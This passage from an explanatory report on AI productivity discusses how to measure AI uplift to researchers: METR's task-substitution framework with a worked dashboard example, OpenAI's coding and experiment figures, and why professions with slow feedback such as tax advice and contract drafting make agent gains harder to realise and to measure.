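The first figure comes from informal polls on Slack, which METR considers very weak evidence. The third comes from a post by Kwa (2026), who argues that a company merging eight times as much code has probably more than doubled what each researcher achieves. He assumes that a line of code is still as good and as concise as before 2025, so the true gain is smaller if agents write longer code than people do. He notes that others at METR disagree with him.

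### Task substitution

People also change what they work on when AI makes some tasks easier, which METR calls task substitution. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three measures of how much AI helps that can differ greatly: the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value.

A hypothetical researcher used to spend her whole eight-hour day analysing data. AI now makes her 1.25 times as fast at that and lets her build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of ten. Each dashboard is worth as much to her as two and a half hours of her old work, so she never built one when it took ten. Now she builds two a day, the most she can use, and spends the other six hours on analysis.

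| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks: how much faster could she do her former day's work? | 8 ÷ 6.4 hours | 1.25 times |
| New tasks: how long would today's work have taken without AI? | (7.5 + 20) ÷ 8 hours | 3.4 times |
| Value: how much more is a day's work worth? | (7.5 + 5) ÷ 8 hours | 1.6 times |

If someone asks her how long today's work would have taken without AI, she can truthfully say more than three times as long. Her employer has gained much less than that, because she would never have spent 20 hours on two dashboards. Counting dashboards, or lines of code, would exaggerate the gain even more.

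Task substitution probably explains part of the difference between Anthropic's twelvefold and twofold gains, and bottlenecks explain another part. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but it expects overall progress to rise less than these activities do. As agents take over the tasks that are easiest to automate, the remaining tasks take up more of people's time and limit overall progress. A twelvefold gain in writing code does little to shorten an experiment that needs three weeks on a fixed number of processors.

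A similar change could affect OpenAI's success rates. If researchers have started asking for small tools that they would never have built themselves, the October rate covers a different mix of work from the March rate. The estimated human time for such a tool may be several hours, but the agent hasn't necessarily saved anyone those hours.

### Occupations with slower feedback

Software should be among the easiest fields in which to turn an agent's ability into finished work, because a programmer can often find a mistake within minutes and undo it. A tax adviser may not discover a mistake until the authorities audit her client two years later. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task correctly only about 1% of the time. The adviser can't rely on automatic retries to raise that to 85%, because the agent has no way to detect which steps went wrong.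 She has to check each step herself, which limits how much time the agent can save her.

The gains would also be harder to measure. Experienced developers misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by 39 percentage points, even though they knew when each task started and ended. A solicitor can count the contracts she drafts with an agent, but a badly worded clause may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute. Her firm could produce many more contracts for years before finding out what they were worth. OpenAI's method of leaving out every task with an uncertain result might exclude most of the firm's work.

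Agents may do well at the letters and summaries that fill much of an office day, even where feedback is slow. OpenAI's agents did better at communication and analysis than at building infrastructure. But people also need feedback to learn which tasks an agent can handle. OpenAI's researchers could learn this in a few weeks of daily use, and some of the rise from 23% to 46% may reflect what they learned. In a profession where results take years to appear, users would learn more slowly, so their success rate could rise more slowly even with the same models.
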